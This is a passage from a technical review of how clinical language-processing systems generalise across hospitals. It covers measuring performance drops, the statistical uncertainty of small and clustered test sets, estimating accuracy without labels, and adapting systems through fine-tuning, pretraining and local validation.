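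When the procedure was repeated with other kinds of text, average F1 fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Each test set had about 10,000 questions, which makes sampling error small, so the distribution gap must account for most of the two larger drops.

Pal gives the formula but doesn't estimate its terms. CLIFT's losses of 44 to 77 points are too large for chance or model selection to explain, so nearly all of the loss must come from the distribution gap. But this term combines the effects of new notes, new questions and new rules for marking answers. Miller and colleagues could attribute their drops to the text because they kept the procedure for writing and answering questions the same.

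### Harder data or a failure to generalise?

A system can also score lower at a new hospital because the notes there are harder for any system. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, recommend comparing the system with one trained on data from the target domain, in this case the new hospital.

Suppose a model scores 90 at hospital A, where it was developed, and 75 at hospital B. If a model trained on B's notes scores only 80 there, 10 of the 15 points lost reflect harder data, and 5 reflect training at a different hospital. If the model from A also scores 75 at hospital C, where a local model scores 70, it has generalised well despite the same 15-point drop.

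Calderon and colleagues call the loss from the source score the source drop, and the shortfall from the local model the target drop:

source drop = target drop + (source model's score at home − target model's score at home).

The negation study included local classifiers, so we can apply this to the classifier trained on i2b2:

| | Tested on SHARP | Tested on MiPACQ |
|---|---|---|
| i2b2 classifier on i2b2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
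| i2b2 classifier on the target | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| Local classifier on the target | 93.5 | 73.6 |
| Source drop | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| Target drop | 18.8 | 1.7 |

The source drops on SHARP and MiPACQ are similar, but their causes differ. On SHARP, a local classifier did far better, so almost all of the loss came from training elsewhere. On MiPACQ, the local classifier did hardly better than the one trained on i2b2. MiPACQ may have harder sentences, fewer negated examples or less consistent labels, none of which would result from training the classifier elsewhere.

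Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 such shifts, using 21 models on seven general language tasks. For fine-tuned question answering models, the difference between the two home scores explained 75% of the variation in source drop and 14% of the variation in target drop. The 75% is partly arithmetic, since the difference is a component of the source drop. A model's score on a new domain correlated with the local model's score there (rank correlation 0.68) but not with its own score at home (−0.06).

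Human scores can also serve as the comparison. Miller and colleagues practised on 500 questions each, then answered about 1,000 from each test set. Their F1 fell by 0.1 points on the newspaper articles, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The Amazon questions were therefore slightly harder for people too, but that leaves about 14 points of the models' 17-point loss unexplained.

CLIFT includes neither a human score nor a model trained on the target data. If doctors scored only 50 on its obesity questions because the answers were badly marked, the models' average of 15 would look less poor.

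### What 50 questions can show

For a share *p* of correct answers among *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

DocReader scored an exact match of 40% on 50 questions in the 2020 test, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. On new questions, it answered 5 of 17 correctly, or 29%, with a margin of 22 points, so its true rate could be from about 8% to 51%.

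The difference between two small groups is even less certain. DocReader got 7 of 12 questions right on known templates, 29 points better than on new questions, but the margin of error for this difference is 35 points. Exact match alone therefore can't establish that the new questions were harder, though the F1 scores and the intermediate result for paraphrases also suggest that they were.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals of this kind are too narrow for small test sets. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. When a system gets 17 out of 17 right, for example, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson score interval, a standard alternative, runs from 82% to 100% in this case, and from 13% to 53% for 5 out of 17.

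Resampling the same results doesn't create more evidence. *MedSlice* ran each model three times and resampled each run 1,000 times, which gave 3,000 sets of scores, and then tested the differences between models for significance. If the tests treated the 3,000 sets as separate observations, the p-values would depend heavily on the number of resamples.

### Many questions on few notes

All these calculations assume the questions are independent, but questions about the same note are not. If a note is full of unusual abbreviations, a system may fail on most of the questions about it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about reading tests with several questions per passage.

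Let *m* be the number of questions per note and *ρ* the correlation between a system's results on two questions about the same note. With equal numbers of questions per note, *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. CliniQG4QA has 1,287 questions on 36 notes, and DocReader's exact match was 63.5%. Nobody has published the correlation, but the margin of error depends heavily on it:

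| Correlation within a note | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,287 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 288 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 113 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 36 | 15.7 |

Adding questions to the same notes soon stops helping, because they can never be equivalent to more independent questions than the number of notes divided by the correlation *ρ*. The test set for emrQA's Relation subset has 181,464 questions but only about 85 notes, so if *ρ* is 0.1, it is equivalent to fewer than 850 independent questions.

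Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from the results themselves, without choosing a value for *ρ*. For each note, they add up how far each question's score *s* lies above or below the overall mean *s̄*, and then square the total. The clustered standard error is

(1/*n*) × √(Σ over notes of [Σ over the note's questions of (*s* − *s̄*)]²).

If a system tends to do well or badly on a whole note, the deviations add up and the error grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that intervals based on this formula are also too narrow when data are scarce, and favours a Bayesian model that accounts for the grouping. Either method requires knowing which questions share a note. Pal doesn't say how many patients' notes CLIFT's 7,500 questions are based on, so a reader can't calculate a proper margin of error from the paper.

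### The metric can decide the size of the drop

Pradeepkumar and colleagues trained their EEG report writer at Brigham and Women's Hospital and tested it at Massachusetts General Hospital. They measured the target drop by comparing this system with a version trained at Massachusetts General.

They used several measures of similarity to the neurologist's report. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so that different words with similar meanings can match. Scores from a language model that received the patient's history but no EEG provide a useful baseline:

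| | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at Massachusetts General | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| Trained at Brigham and Women's | 0.359 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-4B, no EEG | 0.304 | 0.798 |

ROUGE-1 fell by 36% between hospitals, while BERTScore fell by only 8%. Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that the transferred system kept much of the reports' meaning but did not reproduce the other hospital's style. The hospitals' reports differed in style, with Massachusetts General's having more sections and covering more types of visit.

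This conclusion is doubtful because a baseline model that had never seen the EEG had nearly the same BERTScore as the transferred system. By BERTScore, the transferred system kept only about 6% of the local system's advantage over the baseline, compared with 22% by ROUGE-1. A small percentage drop in BERTScore can be a large loss if even poor reports score close to 0.8. The transferred system's BERTScores also varied more between reports, so a few failed outputs may have pulled its average down.

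Neither measure checks whether a report is correct. If the neurologist wrote "No epileptiform discharges were seen" and the system wrote "Epileptiform discharges were seen", ROUGE-1 would be 0.89 despite the opposite meaning. Six experts rated the system's reports, but apparently only those from versions trained and tested at the same hospital. Rating reports from versions tested at a different hospital would show whether the transferred system had lost medical content or only local style.

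### Three specialties in one hospital

In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) kept the hospital fixed and varied the specialty. They collected 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III that named a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology (lung medicine). A physician and a physician-scientist labelled each sentence "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", according to whether the patient had the disease. An example of a "Maybe" is "Some left heart failure cannot be excluded since the patient is supine".

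They made seven training sets: one for each specialty, one for each pair and one for all three. The sets had similar numbers of sentences, however many specialties they covered. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, on each training set and tested every model on seven matching test sets, which gave 49 results.

For the models trained on one specialty, the mean AUC was 0.92 on the same specialty, 0.87 on test sets that included it among others, and 0.83 on specialties absent from training. The individual results are less regular. These are the AUCs for recognising "Yes" sentences:

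| Trained on | Oncology test | Cardiology test | Pulmonology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.899 |
| Cardiology | 0.728 | 0.868 | 0.888 |
| Pulmonology | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| The two other specialties | 0.735 | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| All three | 0.965 | 0.896 | 0.950 |

The oncology model scored 8 points lower on cardiology than on oncology, but it still outperformed the cardiology model there (a negative target drop), so the loss doesn't show a failure to generalise. The cardiology model scored 14 points lower on oncology than on cardiology, and 25 points below the oncology model.

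The kind of note is a likely reason for the difference. Discharge summaries supplied 68% of the oncology sentences but only about 3% of the cardiology ones, and every sentence in the oncology test set came from a discharge summary. The cardiology model therefore had to handle a new kind of note as well as new diseases, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Khambete and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also split the data by sentence rather than by patient, which may have raised the scores within a specialty.

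Models trained on more specialties did better on every test set. Much of this gain came from including the test specialty in training. When it was left out, models trained on both other specialties had a "Yes" AUC about 3 points higher on cardiology and 2 points higher on pulmonology than the average of the two single-specialty models. The difference on oncology was almost zero.

The size of the drop in performance also depends on the metric. When the oncology model moved to cardiology, its AUC for "No" sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.87. With the threshold set to find 90% of the "No" sentences, its precision fell from 0.94 to 0.22, so nearly four in five of its "No" labels were wrong.

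### Predicting a drop from the text

Khambete and colleagues also tested whether the text alone could predict performance, since a hospital could then check a system without labelling any notes. They used SciBERT to represent each sentence as 768 numbers, calculated the cosine distance between every training sentence and every test sentence, and took the median. The cosine distance between two sentences is 0 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it grows as the directions diverge.

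These medians averaged 0.230 when the training and test specialties were the same, 0.237 when they partly overlapped and 0.245 when they were different. An increase of 0.01 in the distance was associated with a fall of about 0.05 in the AUC for "Yes" sentences. The distance explained 35% of the variation in AUC for "Yes", 30% for "No" and almost none for "Maybe". The 49 results behind these figures are not independent, because they come from overlapping training and test sets.

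A single distance also doesn't capture how performance depends on the direction of transfer. The distance was similar from oncology to cardiology (0.249) and from cardiology to oncology (0.253), but the "Yes" AUC was 0.897 in the first direction and 0.728 in the second.

Calderon and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often different domains use each word. Among fine-tuned models, the correlation between this divergence and the target drop was 0.73 for judging the sentiment of reviews but only 0.02 for question answering. The question answering domains were topics within Wikipedia, where drops were small, so there was little to predict.

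No measure of text distance can detect answer shift. If two hospitals had identical notes but different rules for marking a dose, the distance between their notes would be zero.

### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Other methods estimate the target score itself. Importance weighting uses labelled source examples, but counts each in proportion to how common its type is at the target:

estimated accuracy = average over source examples of [*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)] × (1 if correct, 0 if not).

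The earlier system was right on 95% of discharge summaries and 70% of intensive care notes at the source, which had nine summaries for every intensive care note. If the target has equal numbers of each, a source summary counts as 0.56 of an example and a source intensive care note as 5. The estimated accuracy at the target is then 82.5%, which is correct as long as the system's accuracy on each type is the same there. In practice, estimating *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) for whole notes is much harder than counting two types. Like weighted training, the method also can't make up for types of note that the source lacks.

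Another approach estimates accuracy on the target notes from the model's average confidence. This works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. The estimate will be too high if the model is just as confident about unfamiliar notes but wrong more often.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed if there is no limit on how the target can differ from the source. If a system marks "HCTZ 25mg daily" in every note of a certain kind, its marks are all correct if the target's annotators mark the whole phrase and all wrong if they mark only "25mg". The unlabelled notes are the same in both cases, so no calculation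 on them can distinguish the two.

*A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, SUDO, and reports tests on clinical notes as well as images. SUDO groups target examples by the probability the system assigned them. For each group, it temporarily labels all the examples positive, trains a new classifier to distinguish them from known negative source examples, and tests the classifier on labelled source data. It then labels the group negative and repeats the process with known positive source examples. If one labelling produces a much better classifier, the group probably consists mostly of that class. If both work about equally well, the group is probably mixed and the system's predictions for it are unreliable.

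SUDO can help a hospital choose between systems or decide which predictions to check, but it doesn't give an accuracy figure. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it to rank chest X-ray models.

Even labelled target data can be misleading if only some patients have labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trained a prediction rule on structured intensive care records from one hospital and estimated its error at three others. Patients whose doctors had not ordered the relevant laboratory test had no label. When the patients differed between hospitals and some labels were missing, correcting for only one of these problems could misstate the error. The same could happen with notes if only tested patients get a reference diagnosis.

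A small random sample of labelled target notes avoids most of these assumptions. If a system is right on 80 of 100 independent notes, the margin of error is about 8 points.

### Measuring shift in users' prompts

The questions people ask can also change once a system is in use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures this change in WildChat, a collection of real prompts to OpenAI's chatbots. The prompts are general rather than clinical, but a hospital could apply the method to logged questions about its notes.

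Researchers grouped English prompts by period, by type of user and by place. For each of 192 pairings of a training group with a test group, they fine-tuned one model on prompts and responses from the training group and an "oracle" model on data from the test group. GPT-4o judged which model responded better to the test prompts.

MAUVE measures the difference between two sets of prompts using numerical representations of the text, and values near 1 mean the sets are very similar. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

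| Groups differ in | MAUVE | Oracle won | Oracle lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Averaged over the three rows, the oracle won 73% of comparisons. This figure is the share of comparisons lost, although Seegmiller and Preum describe it as a 73% average loss in performance. It doesn't measure the size of the loss, because a model that was slightly worse every time would lose 100% of comparisons.

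MAUVE doesn't predict the results across rows. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the oracle's advantage was far greater in the comparisons between user types. The design probably explains part of this. In the comparisons over time, the oracle's training data included all the months available to the other model, plus later ones. In the comparisons between user types, the two models' training data had no users in common. Heavy users also often resent the same prompt with small changes, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

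Within the comparisons over time, both the shift and the oracle's advantage grew as the gap between training and test prompts lengthened.

### Checking that a test site is independent

Before calling a test external, researchers should check what the source and target share, since hospitals with different names can still be connected. Both hospitals in the EEG study belong to Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners HealthCare), so they may share staff, software and patients. The study's total of 9,048 patients is the sum of the two hospitals' counts, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone attended both. Where privacy rules allow, researchers can compare patient identifiers before removing them and search for long identical passages. They should also ask whether anyone who wrote the rules or prompts had seen the target notes, and whether the same people labelled both sets.

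Pretraining can also expose a model to the test notes. Two of the models that Pal tested on CLIFT had been pretrained on MIMIC-III, the source of CLIFT's test notes. This seems to have helped little. BlueBERT pretrained on MIMIC-III averaged an F1 of 28.0 over the five test sets, and the version pretrained on medical abstracts averaged 27.6. The MIMIC-III pretraining included the notes but not the questions or answers, and exposure to the answers would be a more serious problem.

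Outsiders often can't find out whether a commercial model was trained on the notes used to test it. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the pretraining data of GPT-5 or gpt-oss-120b, so either model may have been trained on MIMIC-III or on works derived from it.

*EarlyDx* (2026) tests whether models have memorised MIMIC radiology reports by cutting each report off halfway through its findings and asking the models to continue. The researchers compared each continuation with the real ending and with a different report chosen at random, because standard phrases will match by chance. An open-weight model reproduced no run of ten tokens from the real endings. Two proprietary models reproduced a few such runs, the longest being twelve tokens, while the comparison with random reports found none. This doesn't prove memorisation,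 because twelve tokens could still be a stock phrase. A model can also learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

Test notes are less likely to have been in a model's training data if they were written after its training ended or have never left the hospital. Researchers must also run the model where its developer can't keep the test notes, or those notes may end up in the training data of a later version.

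## Adapting a system to a new site, and the case for local validation

A hospital that finds an outside system doing badly on its notes can often improve the system before using it. The remedies differ mainly in what they need from the hospital:

| Needed from the target hospital | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Training on notes from several other hospitals |
| Unlabelled notes | Continued pretraining, adversarial alignment, generated questions |
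| Labelled notes | Fine-tuning, editing rules |

*Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (Hartman, Howell and colleagues, 2020) arranges the options for removing identifiers in a similar order, from off-the-shelf to fully customised systems.

Labels are expensive, but they are the only item in the table that can teach a system the target's annotation convention.

### Training on several hospitals

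A model trained at one hospital cannot distinguish local patterns from those that hold elsewhere. If every training report puts the diagnosis under the same heading, the model can rely on that heading without making training errors. If the training data also include a hospital that uses a different heading, relying on the first one causes errors, so training favours cues that work at both hospitals.

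Santus, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Information Extraction Algorithms Generalize Across Institutions?*, measured the benefit of training on more hospitals with 24,881 breast pathology reports from seven institutions. They hand-annotated the reports for nine attributes describing cancer and abnormal cells, then trained the same kind of neural network on reports from one, two or four hospitals. Accuracy across institutions was 93.9% with one training hospital, 95.7% with two and 96.0% with four. The error rate fell by about a third, mostly from adding the second hospital.

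Adding hospitals to the training set improved accuracy at hospitals left out of it, but not at those already included. This suggests that the variety of the reports mattered more than their number.

These conditions were favourable because all the reports concerned one disease and were annotated under one scheme. In the negation study, each corpus had its own annotation rules. Pooling the other three corpora for training improved results on SHARP, but on the NegEx Test Set it did far worse than training on i2b2 alone. Adding data from a hospital whose labels mean something different can make a system perform worse.

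### Continued pretraining on local notes

Pretraining needs no labels, so a hospital can continue pretraining an existing model on its own notes. This exposes the model to local abbreviations and headings in context before fine-tuning for a task.

*NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* (2025) tested continued pretraining on unlabelled local notes, using three BERT-type models on Spanish clinical text. One had originally been pretrained on many languages, another mostly on non-clinical Spanish and the third on Spanish clinical text. The continued pretraining improved all three models on all three tasks.

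This leaves unclear whether the notes had to be local or just clinical. Bear Don’t Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They started from a model pretrained on biomedical articles and made three versions by training each on about 255 million further tokens of hospital text: intensive care notes from Beth Israel, intensive care notes from Columbia University's medical center in New York, or a general selection of Columbia notes. They then fine-tuned and tested every version at both hospitals on two tasks, assigning the 50 most common billing codes and detecting social factors such as smoking and housing.

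The three versions did not differ significantly, although these tasks ought to favour local knowledge. Only 24 of the 50 codes were the same at the two hospitals, and a note may reveal that a patient is homeless only by naming a local shelter. The clinical versions beat the non-clinical models in three of the four tests and tied in the other, so pretraining on clinical text helped, but the source of that text made little difference.

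The result is more convincing for billing codes than for social factors. Each hospital had at least 24,000 training notes for billing codes. The Beth Israel test set for social factors had only 56 notes, so even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

Local pretraining may matter more when labels are scarce. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023) compared two models at predicting readmission among patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. One was pretrained on NYU notes, and the other on clinical text from the University of Florida, along with web pages and biomedical articles. The NYU model had the higher AUC with 1,000 labelled examples, but its advantage disappeared with more. The hospital wasn't the only difference, since only the Florida model's pretraining included the web pages and articles.

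These studies compare pretrained models, which developers then fine-tuned on labels from the target. They don't show that a model already fine-tuned for a task will work elsewhere unchanged, and Bear Don't Walk and colleagues write that such models probably still need local adaptation.

### Making two hospitals' notes look alike

Adversarial alignment uses unlabelled target notes to discourage a network from relying on anything that differs between hospitals. Developers add a second classifier that tries to guess, from the network's numerical representation of a note, which hospital the note came from. The main network trains to do its task on the labelled source notes while making the second classifier fail. It minimises

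*L*(task) − *λL*(hospital),

where *L*(task) is its error on the task, *L*(hospital) is the second classifier's error in guessing the hospital, and *λ* sets how much the guessing counts. If this succeeds, the network can no longer use the hospital as a cue, as the pneumonia model for chest X-rays apparently did.

Matching the representations at two hospitals can also do harm if their patients really are different. When the representations have the same distribution, the system must flag the same share of patients at both hospitals. Suppose 20% of patients have the condition at the source and 2% at the target. A system that flags 20% at both is wrong about at least 18% of the target's patients, and one that flags 2% at both is wrong about at least 18% of the source's patients. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 18 percentage points. Since only the source has labels,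 training will tend to keep errors low there and leave most of them at the target.

Without labels from the target hospital, the method can also match the wrong groups, for example by aligning pneumonia notes at one hospital with heart failure notes at the other.

### Generating questions about the new notes

For question answering, software can turn unlabelled notes into training examples. Yue and colleagues developed CliniQG4QA for this purpose, using emrQA as the source and MIMIC-III notes as the target. It has four steps:

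1. **Pick answer spans.** A ClinicalBERT model, trained on emrQA's answers, labels each token of a new note as the beginning of an answer, the inside of one or neither. A clean-up rule keeps spans longer than three tokens. It merges a shorter span with a neighbour if they are close enough, and otherwise drops it.
2. **Predict question openings.** Another network reads each span and lists the first two words of questions that someone might ask about it, such as "What treatment" or "How often".
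3. **Generate the questions.** A third network completes a question for each opening.
4. **Train.** The question answering model trains on the new pairs alone, because adding the emrQA pairs gave no benefit in early trials.

The method assumes that clinical questions vary less between hospitals than clinical notes do. If so, a question generator trained on emrQA should produce sensible questions about notes outside its training data. It will be poor at producing kinds of question that emrQA lacks, so the method mainly addresses differences in notes.

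Question generators tend to produce repetitive questions, and predicting the openings is meant to reduce this. Given a mention of pain, one of the basic generators produced only "Does the patient have any pain?". With predicted openings, it also produced questions about how the pain was treated and why the patient was taking acetaminophen (paracetamol).

Yue and colleagues tried three generators, each with and without this step. These are the exact-match scores on the CliniQG4QA test set, as ranges over the three:

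| Training questions | DocReader | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| emrQA | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| Generated, without predicted openings | 65.3–67.1 | 60.9–61.4 |
| Generated, with predicted openings | 70.1–71.6 | 65.1–66.7 |

The largest gain over training on emrQA was 8.2 points for DocReader and 3.5 for ClinicalBERT. Without predicted question openings, ClinicalBERT did worse than when it was trained on emrQA, so training on the new notes was not enough by itself. ClinicalBERT may gain less than DocReader because its pretraining already included MIMIC-III notes, though nobody has tested this.

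F1 rose by only 4.1 and 2.3 points, which suggests that part of the benefit came from marking answers more completely. For example, after training with predicted openings, DocReader answered the question about abdominal pain with the whole line, including the suspected cause, instead of just "5. abd pain".

The gains were about half as large, or less, on questions written by experts. With its best generator, DocReader gained 9.3 points on the software-generated questions and 4.5 on the experts' questions, or 14 more right answers out of 312. ClinicalBERT gained 4.1 points on the generated questions and 1.6 on the experts', or five more right answers. The same generators produced the training questions and most of the test questions, which Yue and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. The experts' questions are therefore a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

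Yue and colleagues also found that scores rose as they generated questions from more notes and more spans per note. They measured this on a development set of software-generated questions, so the same doubt applies.

### Fine-tuning on labelled notes

If a new site has labelled notes, developers can fine-tune the system by continuing its training on them. *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems* (2021) compares fine-tuning with other ways of reusing outside data to find identifiers, and found it the most successful. Training on more than one outside source gave an F1 of about 80%. If precision and recall were equal, that would leave about a fifth of the identifiers in the notes, far too many for a hospital that wants to share the notes.

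Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, give a fuller account of what fine-tuning changes. Their model, CancerBERT, was developed at the University of Minnesota to extract eight kinds of detail about breast cancer, such as tumour size and stage. A team at the Mayo Clinic labelled 161 documents under Minnesota's guidelines and used about 97 for training and 48 for testing. These are the F1 scores at Mayo:

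| | Exact match | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota model, unchanged | 0.864 | 0.906 |
| Minnesota model, fine-tuned at Mayo | 0.925 | 0.947 |
| Model built only from Mayo data | 0.932 | 0.952 |

Fewer than 100 labelled documents closed about 90% of the gap in exact match. A third of the improvement disappeared under relaxed matching, so the model had partly learned where Mayo's annotators began and ended a phrase, which differed between the two teams even though they had the same guidelines.

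An average score can hide a loss in a single category. Fine-tuning lowered the exact-match F1 for tumour site from 0.709 to 0.601, while the relaxed score rose slightly. The model was evidently finding more of the sites but marking them differently from the annotators.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that hospitals can reuse such models at low cost. Reusing CancerBERT mostly saves computing, because it avoids the pretraining on about five million Mayo documents that the Mayo-only model went through. Both models then needed the same labelled Mayo documents, and the Mayo-only model, which was not trained on Minnesota's labels, did slightly better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels from one hospital reduce the number needed at the next. The special pretraining also made little difference. BlueBERT, pretrained on medical abstracts and MIMIC-III, reached 0.917 after the same two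 rounds of fine-tuning.

Another of their tests suggests why the unchanged model lost accuracy. They took Minnesota's test notes and replaced the labelled terms with terms that occurred only in Mayo's annotations. CancerBERT's F1 on these notes was 0.616, and an older type of neural network scored 0.210. Both models had relied partly on having seen the terms before, and the older one had done so much more heavily. The test is harder than an actual move to Mayo, because most terms in Mayo's notes also occur in Minnesota's.

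Sometimes a large set of outside labels is more useful than a small local one. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) fine-tuned two small language models to predict readmission, using either NYU's records or MIMIC-III, and tested them on MIMIC-III. Lang1, a clinical model, had a 1.2% higher AUC when fine-tuned on MIMIC-III. Llama 3.2 1B, a general model, had a 2.5% higher AUC when fine-tuned on NYU's records, probably because there were more of them.

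### Editing rules

Developers of a rule-based system can read its errors and correct the rules. In *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, the Michigan team did this with the Mayo Clinic's hip-replacement program. They compared its output with a surgical registry and added missing phrases until the scores on their training notes stopped improving. On separate test notes, errors about the surgical approach (the side from which the surgeon reaches the joint) fell from 17 in 507 cases to 4, and errors about fixation (whether the surgeon used cement) fell from 11 in 256 to 5.

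Iowa had no registry, so a nurse reviewed 100 reports, half for refining the rules and half for testing them. The refined program was right about the approach in all 50 test reports and about fixation in 49. The fixation score of 98% is weak evidence that the program can identify fixation, because a program that always answered "uncemented" would have scored the same. The surgeons had used no cement in 49 of the 50 operations, and the program got the other one wrong.

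A rule change that corrects errors at one hospital can cause them at another. The original rules treated "posterior THA precautions" (THA is total hip arthroplasty, or hip replacement) as too uncertain to count, because "precautions" usually signals a possibility. In Michigan's notes, the phrase reliably meant that the surgeon had used the posterior approach, so the team changed the rule. They also changed the fixation rules, but didn't know whether this would harm performance at Mayo. They recommend that experts from all the sites decide which changes belong in the shared program and which should stay local.

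Even installing the program could be slow. Security clearance took anywhere from days to months, depending on the institution.

### Local fine-tuning at four hospitals

Readmission prediction is unusually convenient for local fine-tuning because hospitals already record the outcome, so nobody has to label the notes. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, used this task to test ClinicLLM, a BERT-type model pretrained on notes from a New York health system. The model uses the admission note to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. They fine-tuned it either on notes from all four of the system's hospitals together or on each hospital's notes separately, then tested it on new patients from the following six months.

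| | Local training notes | AUC, trained on all four | AUC, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 102,275 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Hospital 2 | 51,545 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Hospital 3 | 4,502 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| Hospital 4 | 3,451 | 51.2 | 57.2 |

Rahman and colleagues report that local fine-tuning raised AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%. These are relative changes, and the range leaves out Hospital 1, where AUC fell slightly. The absolute gains were 0.2, 1.7 and 6.0 points. The largest gain, at Hospital 4, raised AUC from near chance to a level still too low to be of much use.

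That gain is also uncertain. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, its test set had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions. An AUC near 55 would then have a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

Local training also improved calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks, at every hospital except Hospital 2, where calibration stayed the same. A hospital that uses the predictions to decide how many patients to call after discharge might value better calibration more than a point or two of AUC.

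Rahman and colleagues tried to improve performance at the two small hospitals by adding about 100,000 similar notes from the other hospitals to the training data. On a random test set from the same years as the training data, this raised AUC by about 4 points at both. On later patients, it lowered AUC by 2.0 points at Hospital 3 and 1.2 points at Hospital 4. A team that tested only on a random split would have adopted a change that made the model worse for later patients.

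The random split also overstated how well the original model would perform on later patients. At Hospital 4, the model trained on all four hospitals had an AUC of 70.9 on the random test set and 51.2 on later patients.

### The argument against one model for every hospital

If a system needs adjusting at each new site, perhaps developers shouldn't aim for one that works everywhere. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who wonders whether findings from several months earlier on COVID-19 patients in China and Italy still hold in his intensive care unit. Practice differs between the places, and guidelines have changed since then.

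Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, turn this doubt into an argument against external validation as the standard test for medical models. A shorter version appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good results at a few outside hospitals don't guarantee good results at the next one.
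2. Patients, care and record-keeping vary between places and change over time, so a fixed model's performance will too.
3. The usual scores don't show whether a model is useful, which depends on what a particular hospital does with its output.
4. Developers can now monitor and update each hospital's copy of a model.
5. Therefore each hospital should test a model before using it and regularly afterwards, and this should replace external validation.

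There is good evidence that a few external tests can't guarantee how a model will perform at the next site. Researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, rather than because they resemble the places where the model will be used. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one favourable external test isn't enough, because populations and ways of measuring differ between places and change over time. But they recommend testing in more places and at more times, so external validation still has a large role.

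How much performance varies between hospitals depends on the task. Youssef and colleagues are most worried about models with "operational inputs", meaning information about how a hospital delivers care. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), one of them, Nigam Shah of Stanford, says that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone. For other models, he proposes that hospitals share recipes for building local ones.

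Clinical notes don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. The way a hospital delivers care shapes every note, including its template and when it reaches the record. But a system that only has to find a stated fact can be fairly stable across hospitals. The hip-replacement rules were about 96% accurate at Michigan before anyone changed them. The heart surgery model in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* showed no significant loss in performance at satellite hospitals that had a different mix of operations and some surgeons who worked only there. The argument is therefore stronger for predicting readmission than for extracting a drug dose.

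The point about usefulness holds for both kinds of task. In the earlier example of a classifier with fixed sensitivity and specificity, precision fell from 0.82 to 0.27 when prevalence fell from 20% to 2%. A test at another hospital can't show whether local staff can cope with about three false alarms for every true one.

Youssef and colleagues propose that a hospital first test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", recording the output without showing it to clinicians and comparing it with what happened to the patients. The hospital could use the same data to fine-tune the model, then keep monitoring it once it is in use. Software companies already do much the same with their own models. Youssef and colleagues also cite a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, which researchers adapted to COVID-19 with a small amount of data from the first weeks of the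 pandemic.

They argue that a hospital should validate a model locally even if the model has already done well on a similar population. Nobody has a validated measure of similarity, they note, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

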